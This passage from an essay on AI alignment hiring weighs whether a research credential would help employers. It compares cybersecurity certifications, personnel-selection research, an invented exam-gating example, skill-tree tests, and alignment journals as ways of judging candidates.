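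None of these safeguards changes who answers the next survey. In the invented example, the exam stopped favouring experimenters only when it gave both approaches equal weight, regardless of how many people worked on each. Equal weighting is easy with two approaches, but with the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's review, each would get less than 1.5% of the exam, and someone would still have to decide what counted as an agenda. A more practical rule is to survey people with and without the credential, and to keep enough jobs and grants open to both groups that people without it don't disappear from the field.

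A certification body could also publish the share of applicants and of successful candidates from each kind of research. In the example, theorists were 40% of the applicants but 31% of those who passed the first exam. A gap like that might mean the theorists were weaker candidates, but the body should have to show this with evidence other than the exam before it uses the results to write the next exam.

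## Whom a credential would select and whom it would exclude

Alignment programmes and employers already turn away most applicants, so a credential would change an existing selection process. Employers could require the credential or weigh it along with other evidence. A certification body could recommend either use, but each employer would decide for itself.

### How AI safety organisations choose people now

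The career changers who found AI safety complicated to enter were among 25 people interviewed in 2026. Eighteen were experienced professionals who were trying to join the field or had already joined it, and seven led organisations or helped them find staff. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Accounts of how long employers spent on each CV ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes. At five minutes each, one person would need about 56 hours to read 670 CVs.

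Employers under this pressure look for shortcuts, some of them vague. One recruiter was told to screen candidates for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, which nobody had defined. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended and whether she used its vocabulary. Someone who has spent a year reading the right forums could answer them easily, while an official who has regulated dangerous technologies for 20 years might fail because she uses different words for the same ideas.

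Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which qualifications or experience counted. Several people told a public health specialist that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, although public health workers often have to act on very little information.

The process also excludes people who can't spare the time or money. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some work tests last several days and take place in person, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or already has a job. Three interviewees could afford to change careers but knew others who couldn't. Seven interviewees no longer felt able to keep trying.

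Several interviewees wanted clearer standards, and suggested role descriptions organised by profession and guides matching jobs in other industries to jobs in AI safety. A recruitment specialist who read the findings said employers were reluctant to hire people they didn't already know because there were no capability frameworks. A framework could help these employers even without an exam, because interviewers would be looking for the same things.

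These complaints mostly concern operations, communications and management, where other industries already have usable job descriptions. An employer looking for an interpretability researcher can read candidates' papers. The interviewees also volunteered, many after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with frustrating experiences may have been more likely to take part. Their accounts are good evidence that informal screening puts off capable people, but they provide little evidence of how many would have been good at alignment research.

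### Certifications in job advertisements

Cybersecurity employers more often prefer certifications than require them. *Examining the Cyber Skills Gap* (Ramezan, 2023) analysed 935 American job advertisements from June 2021. About 21% required a certification and 31% listed one as preferred. The CISSP was the most common, with 279 mentions.

Demand for certifications varied a lot between specialties. They appeared in 64% of advertisements for jobs in governance, risk and compliance, and in nearly 60% of those for penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owners' permission. They appeared in only 23% of advertisements for threat intelligence and research. About 10% of that group mentioned a doctorate, compared with 3% of all the advertisements. The group had only 39 jobs, many of which were not really research. Still, employers who wanted researchers seem to have relied more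 on other evidence.

Some employers require a credential that almost no suitable applicant could hold. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025), 34% of the 929 hiring managers surveyed said they required the CISSP for entry-level jobs, although it takes five years' experience, which beginners lack. ISC2 criticised these requirements as unrealistic, even though it sells the CISSP.

The problem seems less common in job advertisements than in the survey. Marquardson and Elnoshokaty (2020), in *Skills, Certifications, or Degrees*, found the CISSP in only 4.8% of advertisements for entry-level jobs, while 60% listed a degree. The samples come from different years and countries, and managers may select more requirements in a survey than they would list in a real advertisement. But a requirement that makes no sense can remain for years if whoever writes the advertisement doesn't know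 what the credential involves. An alignment certification would face the same risk, especially among funders and new organisations with no researchers of their own.

The best argument for requiring a credential is the number of applications. Dan Houser, who chaired ISC2's board in 2024, wrote in the foreword to ISC2's report that recruiters often receive more than 1,000 applications on the first day, many of them polished by AI. A recruiter can verify a certification in seconds, and an independent body has already checked the holder's knowledge. This would appeal to an employer with 670 applications to read. However, 84% of the managers in ISC2's survey also used skills tests for junior applicants, so most of them wanted more than a certificate.

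### Whether certified people do better work

Surveys of certified people are encouraging but weak evidence that certification helps. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 certified people in six countries, and many reported improvements in their technical knowledge and job performance. But people who have spent money and months on a qualification are likely to think it helped. The *2026 Value of Cybersecurity Certifications Report* (2026), which gives the survey results in more detail, reports that 44% took their first certification to qualify for a job. Some of the benefit they report may therefore be that they met a job requirement.

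*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) cites a survey in which 97% of IT decision-makers also thought certified staff added value to their organisation. But they were judging people they had chosen to hire, and neither survey compared certified staff with similar uncertified staff doing the same work. An employer could make that comparison by paying to certify some volunteers, chosen at random.

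NIST's NICE programme, which maintains the cybersecurity workforce framework, aims to make sure that certifications measure whether people can perform the framework's tasks. This suggests that certifications don't yet do so reliably.

Experience with standard problems may also be less useful on new ones. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) cites experiments in other fields in which experts did about as well as novices when a problem was new and ready-made rules didn't help. Alignment researchers often face such problems, so employers might learn less from testing them on established methods than from testing network engineers that way.

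A credential requirement is most likely to exclude self-taught experts, and the National Research Council's committee warned that credentials could give employers false certainty about who is best for a job. It also worried that a strict code of ethics could keep out former hackers who had broken the law but knew a great deal about attacking computers. An alignment certification might similarly refuse people who had worked on making AI more capable. Some funders would want that, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about how developers train large models.

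### What predicts performance in established jobs

Psychologists have studied for decades how well employers can predict job performance. They usually report the correlation between applicants' or employees' scores and supervisors' later ratings, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance were too high because researchers had over-corrected for missing data on people who weren't hired. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its employees have similar scores, and the test looks less useful than it is. Researchers had therefore adjusted the correlations upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, most of whom had not been hired using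 that test, so those studies needed little or no adjustment.

The table gives the old and revised correlations from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column translates the revised figure, r, into the share of people with above-average scores who also turn out above average at the job. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the share is

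½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

A coin toss would give 50%.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Above-average scorers who do above-average work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

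Knowledge tests predict job performance nearly as well as structured interviews, and much better than the informal conversations many employers rely on. Their results also vary less from one setting to another than those of structured interviews. Years of experience, which the CISSP requires, predict almost nothing about performance, although a five-year minimum might still keep out complete beginners.

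No method is good enough to use alone as a strict gate, but employers can do better by combining several. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and tests of general ability, and found an average correlation of 0.47. They also point out that knowledge tests and work samples don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. Many newcomers to alignment research learn the skills this way.

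The choice of test affects which groups pass, and a practical test such as a work sample is not necessarily fairer than a written one. In the American data, Black candidates scored on average 0.54 standard deviations lower than White candidates on knowledge tests, 0.67 lower on work samples and 0.23 lower in structured interviews. If half the White candidates passed, and scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, about 29% of Black candidates would pass the knowledge test, 25% the work sample and 41% the structured interview. The knowledge test figure comes from people already in work, so the gap among applicants could be different.

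Critics say the revised estimates involve too many subjective decisions, though their criticism has focused on tests of general ability. All these studies also need a measure of good performance, which is a greater difficulty for alignment. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and they disagree more when the job is complex. In alignment research, a supervisor also works within a particular research agenda. An exam could predict her ratings well because it is based on the same view of good research.

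Selection may also explain why fellows' coding scores at MATS hardly predicted mentors' ratings. MATS had used the scores to decide whom to admit, so fellows' scores probably varied less than applicants' did. The coding test may be more useful for rejecting very weak applicants than for ranking strong ones.

### When a gate finds more good people than chance

Requiring a credential can help an employer while shutting out part of the field. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people apply for research jobs. Thirty are strong researchers with a conventional background, such as a computer science degree and a known fellowship. Another 20 are equally strong but have an unconventional background, and the remaining 950 would not do well. The employer has time to review a little over 200 applications properly, and it recognises every strong researcher among them.

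An exam passes 80% of the strong conventional applicants, 30% of the strong unconventional ones and 20% of everyone else:

(30 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.3) + (950 × 0.2) = 24 + 6 + 190 = 220.

By reviewing only those 220, the employer finds 30 strong researchers, six of them unconventional. If it reviewed 220 applicants at random, it would expect to find 11, of whom 4.4 would be unconventional. The exam gives conventional applicants a large advantage, but the employer still finds slightly more strong unconventional researchers than it would by reviewing at random.

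Suppose that only a third of the strong unconventional applicants take the exam, perhaps because they live far from a test centre or don't know that employers want it. If 30% of those who take it pass, only 10% of the whole group gets through. The 216 people who pass then include two strong unconventional researchers, while a random selection of 216 applicants would include 4.3 on average. The employer might not notice, because those who pass still include 26 strong researchers in all, compared with about 11 in a random selection.

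A gate finds more passes in a group than a random review of the same size only if the group's pass rate is higher than the overall rate, because the number of passes is the number reviewed times the pass rate. The gate did better in the first case (30% against 22%) and worse in the second (10% against 21.6%).

Employers don't choose at random, so a proposed credential should also do better than their current screening. They could estimate how many strong researchers either method misses by fully reviewing a random sample of the people it rejects. One employer would learn little from this alone, because in the first case only 20 of the 780 rejected applicants are strong researchers, and a sample of 50 would contain only one or two of them. Several employers would have to pool their results.

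A work test gives people without the credential another way in. Suppose everyone spends two hours on a small research task instead of taking the exam, and 60% of the strong applicants pass, whatever their background, along with 20% of the others. Like the exam, the test passes 220 people and finds 30 strong researchers, but 12 of those 30 are unconventional. The test is no more accurate overall than the exam, but its mistakes are spread more evenly across backgrounds.

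| How the employer chooses whom to review | Reviewed | Strong researchers found | Unconventional among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 220 | 11 | 4.4 |
| Exam as a gate | 220 | 30 | 6 |
| Exam as a gate, few unconventional applicants take it | 216 | 26 | 2 |
| Work test for everyone | 220 | 30 | 12 |
| Exam, or work test for those who didn't pass it | 384 | 42 | 14.4 |

In the last row, the employer treats the exam as a signal. People who passed go straight to review, and the other 780 can take the work test. This finds the largest number of strong researchers but takes the most work, because the employer has to mark 780 tests and review 164 more applications. At 15 minutes a test, the marking alone would take 195 hours. The result also depends on the optimistic assumption that people who failed the exam are no more likely than others to fail the work test.

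A two-hour test for 1,000 applicants also takes 2,000 hours of their time, nearly all of it spent by people who won't get the job. Employers could reduce this by sharing one test. One of the people interviewed in 2026 suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American programme for graduates of any subject. Candidates took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer like the federal government, but a few organisations could agree to accept each other's test results.

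### Exams, portfolios and trials

The work test helps unconventional applicants in the example only because of the assumption that background doesn't affect the result. Whether that would be true depends on the test.

A supervised written exam is the cheapest way to test many people, and examiners can mark it without knowing who wrote it, which protects applicants who don't know anyone in the field. The exam also favours people who have learned the standard vocabulary, and in alignment research the examiner has to choose whose vocabulary to treat as standard.

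A practical exam relies less on vocabulary. The exam for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a certification for penetration testers, is a 24-hour practical test, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020). A self-taught hacker who breaks into the target has shown that she can do it, even if she can't name the technique. Employers seem to value this. In Ramezan's sample, advertisements for penetration testers mentioned the OSCP more than any other certification, while the CISSP came fourth. But not everyone can set aside 24 hours, and doing so may be especially hard for parents of young children or people with some disabilities.

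Alignment's closest equivalent to cybersecurity's practical exams is the simulated AI control exercise, which would select people who are good at control. A practical exam for theorists would be harder to design, because they can rarely find a useful definition in a day.

Certification bodies can also require research. In 2020 the gold level of GIAC, another well-known set of cybersecurity certifications, required a research paper as well as multiple-choice exams. An alignment certification could do the same, testing basic technique in an exam and requiring a paper only at the higher level.

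A portfolio lets applicants choose work that shows what they can do, which suits people with unusual skills. But they need free time to produce it. One career changer in the 2026 interviews had built evaluation tools at night and at weekends without pay. Another, with ten years' experience in product management, was advised to build something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count. Employers could help make this clearer by publishing two or three portfolios that got people hired, from different research agendas, and explaining why they did.

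A trial with a mentor gives the most information about how someone works. In the 2026 interviews, one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. Trials can include people whom every other method would reject, but only if the organisation pays them and lets some of them work remotely. Trials are too expensive to run for more than a few finalists, so an employer still needs some way to choose them.

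### Blackbelt's tree of tests

One proposal, a website called Blackbelt, would break an alignment researcher's training into many small tests, arranged in trees of skills. Its designer described it after failing to get into several fellowships. A learner would usually have to pass the tests for simpler skills before attempting a harder one. She might start by summarising a technical report in 100 words and later prove a mathematical lemma. At the top of a tree, the test could be to convince several established researchers that her plan for alignment would work.

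People who passed a test earlier judge new attempts. The most active of them form a council that votes on whether to admit each learner. Admitted learners can see advice left by earlier members. Whoever creates a skill must pass its test first, so that learners have at least one example to study. A learner who fails loses only time. Anyone who thinks a council is unfair can create a rival tree with the same prerequisites and different judges.

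A credential made up of many small tests would help someone who lives far from London or Berkeley and can't spend a summer on an unpaid project. She could build a record one test at a time, and an employer could look at the work behind each pass. Its designer also argues that many tests with little overlap are harder to cheat on than a single exam.

The tree could still become a barrier to entry. Its designer concedes that if researchers agree on a few very good tests, alternative routes will become harder to offer. Rival trees would protect minority research agendas only if employers looked at them. The design also lets a council reject people it suspects of wanting to make AI more capable, which would bring back the values screening that career changers already find hard to understand.

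Someone also has to judge the attempts. If 500 learners each made 40 attempts and a council spent ten minutes on each, judging would take more than 3,300 hours. Much of that work would fall on people who could otherwise be doing research, although learners who had just passed a basic test could judge others on it. A funder could try one small tree for evaluations, where judges are most likely to agree, and have two separate councils mark the same attempts to see whether their marks agree.

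### AI help in tests

All these tests have to work even when candidates use AI. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compared 11 models on six sets of cybersecurity questions, several modelled on certification exams. On questions about Cisco's networking products, the top models scored at least 80%, a typical pass mark for professional certifications. Many also passed a set on industrial system security. They did much worse on questions about a specialised standard for those systems, and only one passed, with 81%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

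An employer therefore learns very little about a candidate from an unsupervised written test. A supervised exam without AI would prevent cheating, but it might select people for knowledge they could look up in seconds at work. Such an exam would make most sense for testing knowledge people need to notice when an AI system is wrong, such as how related test cases affect sampling error.

Employers could instead allow AI and make the task harder, for example by asking candidates to find the fatal flaws in one of the AI-written papers from Kirgis's study. This resembles the work more closely, but candidates who can afford the strongest models would have an advantage unless the employer gave everyone the same tools. Employers would also need to check the test regularly, because once a model can find the flaws without help, passing no longer shows much about the candidate.

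A conversation afterwards is an easy safeguard. One recruiter in the 2026 interviews had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. An interviewer could ask every candidate the same few questions about her submission, such as which result surprised her and what she would have done if the main experiment had failed. Asking everyone the same questions would also make this a structured interview, the method with the highest correlation in Sackett and colleagues' table.

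### Judging the work instead of the person

Security researchers can build a reputation without any certification by finding and reporting a flaw in widely used software. A real flaw can be listed in a public catalogue called CVE, and other researchers can check the details. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* lists such discoveries beside the certifications of the people it tested. One participant had three certifications and had also found serious flaws in applications with between 500,000 and 1.5 million users. An employer can see from these discoveries that the participant has found important flaws in real software, which no exam result can show.

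Alignment researchers have fewer results that everyone can check in this way. A reproducible case of a model deceiving its users and a counterexample to a published theorem both come close. For most other work, someone has to judge its quality, and there has been no obvious place to get that judgement.

*The Alignment Journal* is an attempt to provide one. It started by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Editors assess whether a paper is correct, whether it gives real insight into intelligent systems, and whether it would be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. A paper can therefore qualify without impressing every school of thought. The journal also welcomes negative results, such as proofs that an approach cannot work.

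*An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a journal that would pay reviewers and publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, in which one of the reviewers would explain the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. A hiring manager who couldn't judge a proof herself would learn much more from this than from a line on a CV. The abstract would assess only that paper, not its author's general competence. The proposed spending on reviewers is about $3,000 a paper, which is expensive for an exam but small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

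This approach would exclude people who cannot cover that second figure. Most of the cost is researchers' salaries, so someone who wants to prove herself with a paper needs savings or an employer that already believes in her. An exam is far cheaper for a newcomer. Authors must also post a version of the paper under their own names before they submit it, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote it and may be kinder to people they have heard of.

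Judging papers also requires choosing between research agendas. The journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They will normally reject evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability results that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. An evaluation engineer could do excellent work for years without producing anything the journal would publish. Theorists, who struggle to produce papers during a three-month fellowship, would have a better chance. The journal's focus is a reasonable way to fill a gap, since machine learning conferences already publish a lot of experimental work.

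It would be much less reasonable for funders to expect every applicant to have a paper in the journal. The journal's first announcement, also called *An Alignment Journal*, warned that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". Funders can reduce that risk by accepting several kinds of evidence for the same grant, such as a reviewed paper from a theorist or a tested evaluation with its code from an engineer. They would then need to pay assessors who can judge each kind.
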